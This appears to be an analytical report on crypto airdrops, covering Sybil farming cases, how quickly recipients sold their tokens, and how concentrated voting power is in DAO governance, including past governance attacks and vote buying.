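Messias and colleagues reconstruct from the ledger how a farmer with more than 20,000 ZKsync accounts manufactured a transaction history. Between 23 and 31 July 2023, the farmer airdropped 99.53% of the supply of a worthless token called Gemstone on ZKsync, largely to the farmer's own accounts.

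The farmer had also built an exchange for the accounts to trade on, and kept its code secret. About 95% of the distributed Gemstone tokens passed through the farmer's exchanges, and nearly all of those went to one address. On the ledger, each account had claimed an airdrop and used a decentralised exchange, as a real user might. Trading on one's own exchange is also cheap, because no other trader can profit at the owner's expense and the main cost is network fees.

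The common destination is strong evidence of a single operator. But Messias and colleagues do not report how much these accounts later received from ZKsync, so the number of accounts does not show what share of the airdrop they took.

In the airdrop by 1inch, a service that finds the best price across decentralised exchanges, one address, analytico.eth, received 9.75 million of the 83.6 million tokens distributed. That was 11.66% of the total and about 15,000 times the median grant. Messias and colleagues think the address was probably part of a coordinated farming operation, because it took part in at least 12 other airdrops and held about $7.5 million in tokens in May 2025, but they don't know who owns it.

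An address with a record of collecting airdrops could belong to a farmer or to a wealthy trader who uses many services. The address received its tokens under one identity rather than many. The 1inch program doesn't distinguish claims from other transfers, so Messias and colleagues count everything the project's distribution addresses sent out. The 11.66% figure is good evidence that one party received a large share, but weak evidence of deception.

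The size of an airdrop's largest grant is a poor guide to Sybil claims. In the airdrop of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, the top recipient got 28.77% of the distributed tokens, but it was the project's own governance program. Arbitrum capped each address at 10,250 tokens, so its top recipient got 0.001%, yet farmers may have taken more than a fifth of that airdrop.

### Claimants with inside knowledge

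Somebody inside a project, or close to it, doesn't have to guess at its airdrop's rules as other farmers do.

The clearest case is Ribbon, a service that sells crypto investment products such as options. According to its co-founder Julian Koh, Ribbon emailed its investors on 17 May 2021 to say that it would soon hold an airdrop. On 22 May it took the snapshot that determined which wallets qualified. Between those dates, Divergence Ventures, an investment firm with three employees and an early stake in Ribbon, opened many wallets and bought about $300 worth of Ribbon's products with each. The email had not mentioned the minimum deposit, which turned out to be $100.

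In October, when recipients could first sell their tokens, Divergence moved ether from these wallets, and from wallets it had used as an early investor, into one wallet that carried its name. Its Ribbon-related transactions had brought in more than $2.3 million, but part of that may have come from its ordinary investment, so the extra wallets may have earned less.

The public discovered the scheme because Divergence gathered the money under its own name. If it had sold from each wallet separately, investigators would have seen a few dozen or a few hundred small customers who happened to arrive in the same week. Detection methods look for common ownership and can't show whether an owner had advance notice. Showing that requires outside evidence, which in this case was the date of an email.

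Without such evidence, suspicions can easily be wrong. Messias and colleagues recount that people accused the head of growth at AltLayer, another crypto project, of using inside information to make $200,000 from its airdrop. Others later dismissed it as a coincidence.

A dispute over the airdrop by MYX Finance, a decentralised exchange for derivatives, is harder to settle. Bubblemaps, a firm that maps links between wallets, reports in *Is This a Loophole in the Law?* that 100 addresses eligible for 9.8 million MYX tokens had all received similar amounts of BNB, the currency of Binance's blockchain, from the exchange OKX at about 6:50 am on 19 April 2025. It valued the tokens at $170 million. MYX defended the distribution, saying it had based rewards on users' trading volume and deposits.

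The funding pattern strongly suggests one owner, and MYX's reply doesn't explain it. The reply does matter for whether this was Sybil capture, because splitting activity across wallets gains nothing if rewards are strictly proportional. If MYX used such a rule, the cluster would be one very large trader collecting a proportionate reward. Bubblemaps' evidence doesn't link the owner to MYX.

The highest estimate for any of these projects is for the airdrop of aPriori, a trading infrastructure startup, on 23 October 2025. Bubblemaps' *Live on Monad + Latest Insights* attributes 60% of the airdrop to one entity. ForkLog reports that 14,000 wallets had each received 0.001 BNB through Binance, and that after claiming they moved their tokens to new wallets at the same time. The airdrop made up 12% of the token's supply, so the entity would have obtained about 7% of the supply.

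DL News' *YZi Labs-backed Apriori in crosshairs as suspicious wallets claim 80% of airdrop* gives a different estimate, that 5,800 linked wallets claimed about 80% of the tokens on Binance's blockchain. The two estimates use different totals and perhaps different dates, so they don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that one party took most of the tokens.

According to DL News, the wallets had prepared for the airdrop before aPriori announced the criteria. That could point to a leak, but farmers have acted on rumours before, so it may also have been a good guess. ForkLog reports that the owner is unknown.

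### Automated wallets and AI agents

Farming software already varies its behaviour, as the Jupiter wallets did, and AI could make this cheaper. BeInCrypto's *Delphi Says Airdrops Are Over as 94% of Wallets Dump* reports that Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, believes the cost of fake wallets is collapsing towards zero as automated tools make farming cheap and detection unreliable. Delphi's argument is about where costs are heading and doesn't include an estimate of how many tokens such wallets have taken.

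AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on a user's behalf, particularly weaken the evidence from repeated sequences. A script that performs the same five steps at a thousand addresses leaves a thousand similar histories, but an agent can avoid this by choosing each address's next step separately. The farmer would still have to fund the addresses and collect the proceeds, so money transfers may remain useful evidence for longer than patterns of behaviour.

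AI agents are also becoming users, which gives farmers new activity to imitate. On x402, a protocol agents use to pay for data and computing, an intermediary covers the network fee for each payment, and the ledger doesn't show who controls the payer. A farmer can therefore create a long record of purchases almost for free by paying themselves. If an airdrop rewarded such payments, its activity requirement would do almost nothing to keep farmers out.

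Some projects are trying to give agents identities that others can check. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one such standard, ERC-8004, which has public registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation records. Anyone can use these registries without permission, so an entry is not evidence that a separate person is behind the agent.

The estimates for Arbitrum, Celestia, Linea and aPriori don't distinguish AI agents from ordinary scripts, so the agents' share of past airdrops is unknown.

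### The estimates side by side

The table rates confidence in the stated share separately from confidence that one party controlled the addresses, where the two differ.

| Case | Estimated share | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum, 2023 | 21.8% of tokens; 48% under a much looser definition | Groups of addresses with frequent transfers, plus activity on other networks | Medium for 21.8%, as the full list and error rate are unpublished; low for 48% as a measure of farming |
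| Celestia, 2023 | 26.7% of claimed tokens and 40.8% of addresses, in groups of five or more | Same destination for tokens after the claim | Medium; misses farmers who held their tokens or used several exchange accounts |
| Linea, 2025 | 39.9% of addresses, excluded before the airdrop | Similar histories and links between wallets | Medium that many were farms; no measure of tokens taken |
| ZKsync farm, 2023 | Unknown; over 20,000 accounts | Fake exchange and one collecting address | High for a single operator |
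| 1inch, from 2020 | 11.66% of distributed tokens to one address | Transfers from the project's distribution addresses | High for the share; low for farming |
| Ribbon, 2021 | Unknown; part of more than $2.3 million | Dates of an investor email and the snapshot, then transfers to a named wallet | High for use of inside knowledge |
| MYX, 2025 | 9.8 million tokens to 100 addresses | Similar sums from one exchange at the same time | Medium to high for one owner; low for wrongdoing |
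| aPriori, 2025 | 60% of the airdrop | Identical funding and simultaneous transfers | Medium for one owner; low for a leak |

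## What did recipients do with their tokens?

Most recipients moved their tokens out of their wallets soon after claiming them, many within hours. The number who sold is harder to determine, because the ledger records transfers but not the reasons for them.

Messias and colleagues offer the strictest count of sales. They followed nine airdrops through transfer records up to October 2024, or up to that spring for Arbitrum and Optimism. They identified 3,569 exchange addresses by using public labels and checking which addresses received each token from the most senders. Companies such as Binance ran 3,011 of these, and the other 558 belonged to decentralised exchanges. The researchers counted a recipient's tokens as sold if the recipient's first transfer after the claim went to one of these addresses.

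Four of the nine projects are new here. Lido stakes ether for its customers, ENS sells readable names for Ethereum addresses, Arkham investigates who owns addresses, and dYdX runs an exchange for derivatives.

| Airdrop | Tokens sold in the first transfer | Recipients who sent tokens to an exchange at any time | Median time to reach an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 65.75% | 76.55% | 26 hours |
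| 1inch | 58.67% | 60.24% | 2 hours |
| Optimism | 48.21% | 61.12% | 7 hours |
| ENS | 46.74% | 52.24% | 25 hours |
| Uniswap | 43.69% | 53.77% | 3 hours |
| Tornado Cash | 33.71% | 53.91% | 3 days |
| Arbitrum | 28.64% | 40.36% | 5 days |
| Arkham | 19.79% | 15.63% | 15 minutes |
| dYdX | 13.56% | 22.48% | 1 hour |

The times cover only recipients who reached an exchange. Some of them waited for years, so the averages, 32 days for Uniswap and 69 for ENS, are much longer than the medians. The median recipient transferred the token only once in eight of the nine airdrops and twice in Lido's.

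### What counts as a sale

Depositing tokens at an exchange does not necessarily mean selling them. A recipient may leave them in a centralised exchange's custody, or add them to a decentralised exchange's pool to earn fees from other people's trades.

The count also misses anyone who moved tokens to another wallet before selling. The three airdrops with the lowest rates, Arbitrum, Arkham and dYdX, are also the three whose tokens typically took two transfers to reach an exchange instead of one. At Arkham, almost 99% of recipients moved tokens at least once, but the researchers traced fewer than 16% to an exchange. The rest sent them to addresses without an exchange label, which could be second wallets, farmers' collecting addresses or deposit addresses that exchanges give individual customers. Arkham's 19.79% rate is therefore weak evidence that its recipients kept their tokens.

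The dYdX row also has a counting problem, because the study's 72,870 "recipients" are claims, and the project paid out rewards repeatedly. The average address claimed 1.58 times, so there were about 46,000 addresses. On that basis, about 36% of dYdX's recipients sent tokens to an exchange, rather than 22%.

Lido, at the top of the table, had only 516 recipients, and one of them got 18.79% of the tokens. The others sold 58% of theirs if that address sold at once, and 81% if it did not. If Tornado Cash's own governance program kept its 28.77% of the tokens, everyone else sold about 47% of theirs in the first transfer, which would put Tornado Cash level with ENS.

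Analysts who count emptied wallets get much higher figures. According to Alsie L., more than 75% of the wallets that claimed UNI had sold or transferred it within 7 days, 85% within 90 days, and 93% by November 2022. The pseudonymous analyst 0xTurkey (2022), in *Deep Dive*, found that in July 2022 recipients held 12.7 million of the roughly 136 million UNI they had claimed. Both counts include people who moved their tokens to another wallet of their own.

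BeInCrypto reports that Delphi Digital tracked 3.7 million wallets across six airdropped tokens and found that 78% to 94% of wallets, depending on the token, sold most of their allocation within 90 days. For Arbitrum, one of the six, Messias and colleagues could trace only 40% of recipients to an exchange in the fourteen months after the airdrop. The true share of sellers probably lies between the two estimates, since the exchange tracing misses sales through unlabelled addresses and Delphi's method probably counts some transfers that weren't sales.

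Ordinary users evidently sell their tokens quickly, as farmers do. Messias and colleagues attribute the quick selling largely to farmers, but their data do not separate farmers from other recipients. Few people can have farmed Uniswap's surprise airdrop, yet recipients sold 43.69% of the tokens in their first transfer. The rate was 28.64% at Arbitrum, where farmers may have taken a fifth of the tokens, although some of them gathered their tokens at one address before selling, which lowers that figure.

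### Did recipients keep using the projects?

Airdrops are usually meant to win users as well as spread tokens. To test whether Arbitrum's airdrop did so, Messias and colleagues compared the network with four rivals during 2023, using the 50 days before the airdrop as the baseline.

Arbitrum's daily active addresses stayed about 50% above the baseline. But rivals grew as much without an airdrop, and ZKsync overtook Arbitrum within about two months, perhaps because people hoped it would be next to give tokens away. The ratio of Arbitrum's active addresses to Optimism's fell from 2.6 to 1.83, and Arbitrum's transactions per address fell to less than three-quarters of the baseline.

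That last fall is not clear evidence that real users lost interest. For most of the baseline period, farmers were still making transactions to qualify because they did not know the snapshot had already passed. Once they stopped, activity per address would have dropped even if real users had carried on as before. The one lasting gain the researchers found was in the value of assets people kept on Arbitrum, which rose by more than 50% right after the airdrop and stayed up.

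Alsie L. counted more than 62,000 recipients of Uniswap's airdrop trading on the exchange each week in mid-September 2020, about 10,000 a year later and 4,000 by September 2022. Half of the recipients' wallets had made no transactions on Ethereum for 610 days. Some of their owners had presumably switched to new wallets, and the crypto market had also fallen sharply by then, so the airdrop's effect is unclear. The recipients who stayed traded heavily, accounting for 15% to 40% of Uniswap's weekly volume for much of the time when they made up less than a tenth of its traders.

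Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange for derivatives, gave users 271 million of its HYPE tokens in late 2024. Hecquet (2026), in *86% of HYPE Airdrop Wallets Sold Everything. Was it a success?*, followed all 94,019 recipient wallets for 19 months. By the end, about 72% had left the exchange, and only 11.8% had traded in the previous 30 days. Those active wallets had received 37% of the tokens, and 319 of them, probably professional traders, did 92% of the group's trading. Hecquet runs a company that makes alert software for crypto traders, but the counts come from public records.

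Omelchenko's *Vast Majority of Airdrops Lose Value in Three Months* reports a finding by the data firm DappRadar that activity across many projects typically returns to its earlier level within weeks.

Paying recipients who later leave may still be worthwhile. Halaburda and colleagues point out that reviews, listings and documentation stay useful after their writers leave, and that money deposited for a few months helps other traders during that time. They describe the evidence on lasting effects as mixed.

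The results are more favourable for computer code, the contribution most likely to last. *Just Trading Opportunists?* (2026) examines whether airdrops of governance tokens led outside programmers to contribute more to 127 open-source crypto projects between 2015 and 2025. It uses records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, to measure the share of each project's code changes that came from outsiders.

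Crypto grew enormously in those years, so a simple comparison of before and after would credit airdrops with growth that would have happened anyway. The study therefore uses a method called staggered difference-in-differences. For projects that held an airdrop in quarter g, it measures how the outsiders' share changed from the quarter before the airdrop to some later quarter t, then subtracts the change over the same quarters at projects that never held one:

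effect(g, t) = (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ with an airdrop) − (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ without one)

Y is the average share in each group. If it rose from 5% to 20% at the projects with airdrops and from 5% to 7% at the others, the effect would be 13 percentage points. The final estimate is the average of this effect across every airdrop quarter and every later quarter.

The estimated effect is about 13 points. It relies on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the airdrops, and their trends did not differ significantly beforehand. The rise came more from new contributors than from extra work by existing ones. When the researchers moved every airdrop date back by a year as a test, the effect disappeared, as it should if the airdrops caused it.

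The exact size of the gain is doubtful. Outsiders made only about 9% of the changes on average over the whole study, so a 13 percentage point gain is surprisingly large. Limiting the analysis to two years on either side of each airdrop cuts the estimate to 6.4 points, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Matching projects by age, sector and licence together leaves the estimate at 11.7 points but makes it too imprecise to rule out no effect.

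The study also checked whether programmers stopped contributing after they received tokens. On average, 55% of the outsiders who contributed in one quarter did not contribute in the next. That rate did not rise after airdrops and may have fallen. But programmers whose code passes review are a small and unusual group of recipients, and the study follows GitHub accounts rather than wallets, so it cannot show whether they kept their tokens.

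### Is selling a failure?

Apart from fees and taxes, keeping a token is the same financial decision as buying it at the current price. Someone who keeps 400 UNI on the first day has in effect put $1,200 into a single new token. Few people with little in savings would do that with $1,200 in cash, since they might need the money for rent and the token might lose half its value before the rent is due. It therefore seems odd to blame them for selling.

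Alsie L. suspects that many early Mac users would have sold at once if Apple had given them shares in the 1990s. Selling would have been reasonable for people who only wanted a computer, but they would have missed out on large gains.

For most airdropped tokens, selling early turned out well. Keyrock's *Airdrops in the Barren Desert* examined 62 airdrops from 2024 and found only 8 whose price was higher after 90 days. Adjusting for the general fall in the market did not change this result much. Keyrock is a market maker that also advises token issuers for a fee, but its price counts are easy to verify.

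Later launches did no better. *Analysts Examine Whether It's Better to Sell or Hold Tokens* (Bashir, 2025) reports that over 84% of the tokens launched in 2025 were trading below their launch valuation by late December. According to BeInCrypto, a trader who logged 30 airdrops received since December 2024 found only one still above its launch price. Of ten recent tokens charted in Delphi Consulting's *State of Token Markets* (2026), nine had fallen since launch, four of them by more than 90%. The people who lost money in these cases were those who bought from the recipients.

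The case against selling depends on a few tokens that rose a great deal. Boey's *46% of Biggest Airdrops Hit All-Time Highs in 2 Weeks* covers the 50 largest airdrops up to February 2024. Prices peaked within two weeks for 23 of them, including seven that never rose above their first-day price. The other 27 peaked later, and UNI gained 1,145% in 33 weeks. These peaks overstate what a patient holder would have earned, because nobody could have recognised them at the time.

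A price from years later is a fairer test. *Pump Fun offers $2.5M prize as traders boycott its missing airdrop* (Lyon, 2026) appeared beside a price list that put UNI at $7.07 in late October 2026. An untouched grant of 400 UNI was then worth about $2,800, compared with $1,200 on the first day, a return of about 15% a year. To earn it, a recipient had to hold while the grant rose past $16,000 and then lost most of that value.

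HYPE is the strongest example of gains that sellers missed. Half of them got $6.25 or less per token, the closing price on the first day. Hecquet calculates that recipients sold tokens for $2.81 billion that were worth $14 billion in July 2026, and that only 191 of the 84,682 sellers got more than the July price. By late October the price had risen to $78.17. Blockworks' *Hyperliquid could have the most valuable airdrop ever* reports that 57% of recipients got 100 tokens or fewer. Someone who sold 100 tokens at the median price made $625 and had missed about $7,200 in gains by late October.

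One big winner can make up for many losers, but only for someone who holds them all. Suppose a person receives ten airdrops worth $1,000 each. Nine become worthless, and the tenth rises to 10.7 times its value, as HYPE did between its first-day close and July 2026. Keeping everything yields $10,700, only slightly more than the $10,000 from selling everything at the start, which carries no risk. Someone who receives just one of these tokens and keeps it has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing.

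Everyone receives an airdrop at about the same time, so sellers compete with one another, and perhaps only the fastest get the quoted price. When Wormhole, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, launched its token, the market price valued the whole supply at $13 billion. Users received 17% of the supply, nominally worth $2.2 billion. Keyrock estimates that the markets had only about $6 million ready to trade against those tokens, so most recipients could never have sold at the launch price. The token had fallen 83% by the time Keyrock wrote.

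Small recipients may do worse in such a rush. At Hyperliquid, 89.6% of the wallets with the smallest grants sold everything, compared with 79% of those that received 1,000 tokens or more. The median seller got $6.25 a token, but the median token sold for $11.40, so people with larger grants tended to sell later and for more. This fits the worry that people who need cash soonest sell first and cheaply, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. But farmers with many small wallets would be expected to produce the same pattern, and the ledger does not record anyone's income.

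### Who bought the tokens?

If a payout is meant to create owners, resale does the most damage when there are few buyers. The best evidence on buyers comes from Uniswap. At least 825,000 wallets acquired UNI without having received the airdrop, and Alsie L. found that 26% of them still held some in November 2022, compared with 7% of the recipients. That makes about 215,000 buyers and 15,000 recipients. Judged by the number of wallets, resale replaced nearly all of the original owners with about as many new ones, who had chosen to pay for their tokens, so it did not narrow ownership.

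Only 10.5% of the 5,000 largest holders had received the airdrop, so few recipients became large owners. This does not show that large owners bought up the airdrop, because those 5,000 together held 56% of the supply and the whole airdrop was only 15%.

Hyperliquid was itself one of the buyers. BeInCrypto reports that it absorbed recipients' sales through buybacks funded by more than $1 billion in revenue. Buybacks support the price for sellers, but they also tend to give people who keep their tokens a larger share of the project. In July 2026, 1,586 recipient wallets held more HYPE than they had been given. They had bought 9.8 million tokens, less than 4% of the airdrop, so their purchases account for little of what other recipients sold.

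On this evidence, resale did not lead to the capture of Uniswap's payout, because sellers received the market price and there were many buyers. But resale did defeat the aim of making early users the owners, and it transferred their votes along with the tokens. Hyperliquid's recipients gave up far more by selling, about $11 billion in gains by July 2026. That would be capture only if a few buyers collected most of the gains, and Hecquet's data do not identify the buyers.

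## Who ended up with the votes?

In most projects with governance tokens, a handful of delegates can outvote everyone else. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) examined 21 projects at the end of January 2023 and found that fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the voting power in 17 of them. This is partly because people sold their airdropped tokens, but also because founders and investors often received large allocations at the start and few of the people who kept their tokens vote.

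### From proposal to execution

Projects that settle decisions by token vote usually call themselves DAOs, short for decentralised autonomous organisations. Most of them follow similar steps.

A proposal starts as a post on a forum, and many DAOs then hold an informal vote on it. At Uniswap it had to pass two of these, a "temperature check" and a "consensus check", before it reached the ledger. The formal proposal contains the code that would carry out the change. Only an address with enough votes, either its own or delegated by other holders, can submit one. *1% of Holders Control 90% of Voting Rights in DAOs* (Serfontein, 2022) reports that this threshold was between 0.1% and 1% of all tokens at ten large DAOs. Even 0.1% of all UNI is a million tokens, or 2,500 ordinary airdrop grants.

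A well-designed program counts the votes each delegate held at a fixed earlier moment, often when voting opened, so tokens bought later do not count. Voting lasts several days. The proposal passes if it reaches the quorum and wins a majority, and the program then holds it in a queue for a set time, called a timelock.

During the timelock, anyone can read the code and look for a trick. *Systematizing DAO Governance* points out that this delay can stop a harmful proposal only if someone has the power to cancel it. Some DAOs give that power to a small committee, which protects the treasury but gives a few people a veto.

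### Why the votes are concentrated

The issuer decides how voting tokens are first distributed. *Decentralised Finance's timocratic governance* (Barbereau, Smethurst and colleagues, 2023) studied nine financial projects on Ethereum up to August 2021. It reports that insiders received 63.5% of the tokens at UMA, 55% at Uniswap and 40% at Synthetix, counting the team, early investors and a "beachhead" community of early supporters. The Uniswap figure looks too high because it seems to count ordinary airdrop recipients as insiders. Uniswap Labs reserved 40% for its team, investors and advisers, and the remaining 15 points match the share it gave away in the airdrop.

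Votes became concentrated even without insider allocations. Yearn Finance, which invests its users' deposits, gave all of its first tokens to users and contributors. SushiSwap, a rival of Uniswap, set aside 90% of its tokens for future participants. Votes in both ended up about as concentrated as in the other projects. In eight of the nine projects, fewer than 100 addresses held a majority of the voting power. The exception was Synthetix, where each address's votes are based on the square root of its tokens. Holders can evade this rule by splitting their tokens among several addresses.

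Barbereau and colleagues found that concentration generally rose soon after launch and then levelled off, as it would if a few people bought what small holders sold. Even a launch without insiders can be unequal. Yearn's early users earned tokens by depositing money, so the largest depositors could earn the most. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) makes the same criticism of airdrops that give more tokens to heavier users.

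Many tokens carry no active votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 DAOs as of September 2025, 36 of which require holders to activate their votes. On average, holders had done so for only 21% of the tokens outside the treasury and lock-up schemes.

Some of the unvoted tokens are held on exchanges and in lending programs. In 14 of those 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than all active voters combined. In October 2022, Binance activated the votes of the UNI it held for customers, then reversed this after an outcry and called it a mistake. The reversal kept Binance from gaining voting power, but its customers still couldn't vote with their tokens.

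Active votes also often go unused. In *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) found that fewer than 10% of all tokens took part in the average vote at Uniswap and Compound. By comparison, shareholders vote about 70% of shares at US company meetings. The Uniswap delegate with the second-most votes, 12.8 million, had never voted.

Delegation is meant to solve this by letting busy holders appoint someone who follows the debates. But at Uniswap and Compound, delegates who got at least half their votes from one large holder controlled more than 90% of the delegated tokens. These delegates may have been the large holders themselves.

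ENS made people choose a delegate when they claimed its airdrop. Delegates with broad support held about 60% of its votes in March 2022, and Feichtinger and colleagues found that an average ENS vote represented about 60% of all token holders, directly or through a delegate. Many of the delegates who signed up at that time never voted, but asking people to choose one when they claimed clearly meant that more token holders were represented in votes.

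Some DAOs let only locked tokens vote, to keep out people who buy tokens for a single decision, and this has created a new kind of middleman. At Curve, an exchange for tokens of similar value, holders get the most votes and the largest share of profits by locking their tokens for four years. Many instead give their tokens to Convex, a service that locks them permanently and gives holders a substitute that they can sell at any time. Convex gets the votes, while the holders keep most of the profit. According to Pahari and colleagues, Convex had 53% of Curve's voting power, and a similar service had 65% at the exchange Balancer.

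### What the measurements show

The best-known figure comes from the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis (2022), which found that under 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power, on average, across ten large DAOs, according to GamesBeat. Like the Gini coefficient, this percentage includes every tiny holding, so it can look extreme even where power is fairly widely shared. For example, 306,580 addresses held UNI in March 2022, and 1% of them is about 3,000 addresses, far more than the few that could decide a vote.

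Counting the delegates needed for a majority avoids this problem. The table combines results from Fritsch and colleagues, Feichtinger and colleagues, and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025).

| Project | March 2022 | January 2023 | Published October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 18 | 19 | 1 |

Voting power at Compound and Uniswap has therefore spread a little since 2022, though a small group of voters could still form a majority. Bongaerts and colleagues also found that concentration fell slowly across 48 Uniswap votes between 2020 and 2022.

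The collapse at ENS may be partly due to a difference in which tokens were counted. Feichtinger and colleagues left out tokens held by programs, such as a time-locked contract with about 61% of all ENS tokens. The 2025 figure may include some of these, since Pahari and colleagues found that ENS's treasury tokens had become eligible to vote. If so, the single delegate is the project itself, and whoever directs its vote has the real power.

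Beyond these well-known names, there is little sign that power has spread. *Systematizing DAO Governance* covers 54 DAOs as of 5 October 2026, with delegate data for 52. The ten largest delegates typically held 97.8% of the delegated votes, and two were enough for a majority. In Feichtinger and colleagues' data, the median number needed for a majority was three. The samples differ, so this is not good evidence that power has become more concentrated.

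The same 2026 data show that the quorum is a weak safeguard. In the median DAO, recent votes drew 4.3% of all tokens. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where delegates could reach the quorum, a single delegate could do so alone, though that delegate could still lose if others turned out to oppose the proposal. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than the total of activated votes, so nothing could pass until more holders took part.

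For *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues searched forums, social media and code-sharing sites to identify 68 top voters at four projects. They could not identify about a third of them. Most of the rest were individuals. Crypto companies were the next largest group, and there were some student blockchain societies and venture capital firms. Some voters may also use several addresses.

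### What a majority costs

At Uniswap, a small number of tokens can control a large treasury. Pahari and colleagues put the treasury at 371 million UNI in September 2025. Holders later voted to destroy 100 million, which leaves about 271 million if nothing else changed. At $7 a token, close to the price in October 2026, that is about $1.9 billion.

Suppose someone proposes to take the whole treasury, and other holders cast 43 million votes against it, matching the typical turnout of 4.3% of supply. The proposer needs just over 43 million votes to win, which also meets the quorum of 40 million. Buying that many tokens at $7 each costs about $300 million, so each dollar spent controls more than six dollars of the treasury.

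The price of the token cancels out of this comparison when the treasury consists of the same token. If T is the treasury's share of the supply, q the quorum and t the share voting against, each token bought controls this many treasury tokens:

T / max(q, t)

With T at 27.1%, q at 4% and t at 4.3%, the result is 6.3. Higher turnout raises the buyer's cost, but even if opponents cast 125 million votes, as many as supported Uniswap's fee vote in 2025, the buyer would need about $875 million, less than half the treasury's value.

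An attacker who gained control of the $1.9 billion could not expect to profit by that much. Buying 43 million tokens would push up their price, and raiding the treasury would probably crash it, leaving the attacker with tokens few people wanted. A treasury of dollars or ether is a better target because it keeps its value after the attack. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that the temptation to attack grows as the treasury's value rises relative to that of the delegated tokens. It also notes that a majority can vote to divide the treasury among all token holders, which takes nothing from the minority.

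An attacker may be able to borrow tokens instead of buying them. Borrowing $300 million of tokens for ten days at 5% annual interest costs about $410,000, although the borrower has to put up collateral and find lenders with that many tokens.

### Three contested votes

In April 2022, an attacker gained about 80% of the votes in Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay worth a dollar. Beanstalk's emergency rule allowed a proposal to take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attacker waited out the 24 hours, then got the votes with a $1 billion flash loan. Lenders need no collateral for a flash loan because the ledger cancels the whole transaction unless the loan is repaid within it.

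In one transaction, the attacker borrowed money, acquired the votes, approved the proposal, emptied Beanstalk's funds and repaid the lenders. Press reports cited by Born and colleagues put the loss at $182 million. Beanstalk counted newly acquired votes immediately, so the attacker didn't need to hold any during the waiting period before the vote. A delay after the vote would have given others time to respond. Beanstalk later put a group of people in charge of approving changes.

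In May 2024, a large investor known as Humpy proposed moving some of the Compound treasury's tokens, called COMP, into goldCOMP, a product Humpy's group controlled. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that voters rejected the proposal by 710,978 votes to 95,865. In July, a similar proposal for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, passed by 682,191 to 633,636.

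Humpy had borrowed 118,089 COMP from Compound, more than twice the winning margin. The other supporting addresses had never voted on Compound proposals before this campaign, and the last vote arrived eight minutes before the close, too late for anyone to respond. About 13% of all COMP voted, three times the 2026 median, so unusually low turnout doesn't explain the bloc's win. The proposal would have failed if all of May's opponents had returned to vote against it.

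The bloc followed the rules and gave up the grant in return for a plan to share Compound's profits with holders who locked up their tokens. That settlement would also have paid many other holders. The 2026 study lists seven more DAOs vulnerable to the same approach, including Uniswap, Gitcoin and Hop, because their tokens are easy to buy and they have neither a veto nor protection against last-minute votes.

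In spring 2023, soon after its airdrop, Arbitrum asked token holders to approve a package that included 750 million tokens for the Arbitrum Foundation. These were worth about $1 billion and equalled nearly two-thirds of what the airdrop had set aside for users. During the vote, it became public that the foundation had already lent 40 million of the tokens to a trading firm and sold 10 million for cash. The foundation described the vote as ratifying decisions it had already made.

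Holders voted the package down by a wide margin. The foundation then split it up and agreed to release the remaining 700 million tokens gradually, and holders approved the new version. A separate proposal to make the foundation return the tokens failed. Holders won concessions, but they couldn't reverse spending from before the vote because the foundation already controlled the tokens.

### Paying for votes

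One person's 400 votes almost never change a result, so their owner has little reason to refuse a small payment for them. If a buyer offered $20 to each holder of an ordinary 400-token Uniswap grant, that would cover a transaction fee, which often exceeded $10 in the projects that Barbereau and colleagues studied. Reaching the quorum of 40 million votes would take 100,000 holders and cost $2 million, while buying that many tokens at $7 each would cost $280 million.

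Vote buying requires a way to pay many strangers only if they vote as told. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes a working prototype of a Dark DAO, a program that does this on Ethereum while hiding who took part. The paper also proves that as voting power spreads out, bribery succeeds only on a large scale. Spreading votes widely therefore protects against bribery as long as large bribes are hard to organise, and the prototype makes them easier. The prototype shows that secret vote buying is feasible, but the paper does not show that anyone has yet swung a vote this way.

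Buying tokens just to vote is already common. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in ten of which the attackers bought tokens on the open market and voted with them immediately. At the lending service Aave, one user bought a large holding and kept it only for the duration of two votes. None of the DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' own sample that required locked tokens had suffered such an attack, but the locks encouraged holders to trade their votes for income through services like Convex.

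In *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 230,000 individual votes in decentralised finance and found that how much voters will pay for voting rights depends on their preferences. A market for votes passes them to the people who care most about a decision, including those who stand to gain from it at other holders' expense.

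### Can concentrated voting be a good thing?

Defenders argue that large voters know more, lose more from bad decisions and can't trap anyone, since a dissatisfied holder can sell within minutes.

Much of the work does require expertise. Born and colleagues found that 28% of proposals at the four projects they studied set risk limits, such as how much a customer may borrow against a deposit, and 23% decided which assets to accept. Most recipients of a free token have no informed view on either. A small electorate can also act fast. In March 2023 the failure of Silicon Valley Bank pushed USDC, a token meant to be worth a dollar, down to 87 cents. The lending service MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion of USDC as backing for its own dollar token, and its voters approved emergency limits within 48 hours.

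Large voters also seldom override small ones. Fritsch and colleagues compared the delegates who together held 90% of the voting power with everyone else. The two groups disagreed on 6 of 84 Compound proposals and 1 of 10 Uniswap proposals. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only formal votes. Unpopular ideas may be dropped in forums and informal votes beforehand, and small voters may simply follow the large ones. One big Compound delegate could have reversed the result in five of the nine votes it took part in. Such delegates rarely used this power, but that is weak evidence of what they would do with a large sum at stake.

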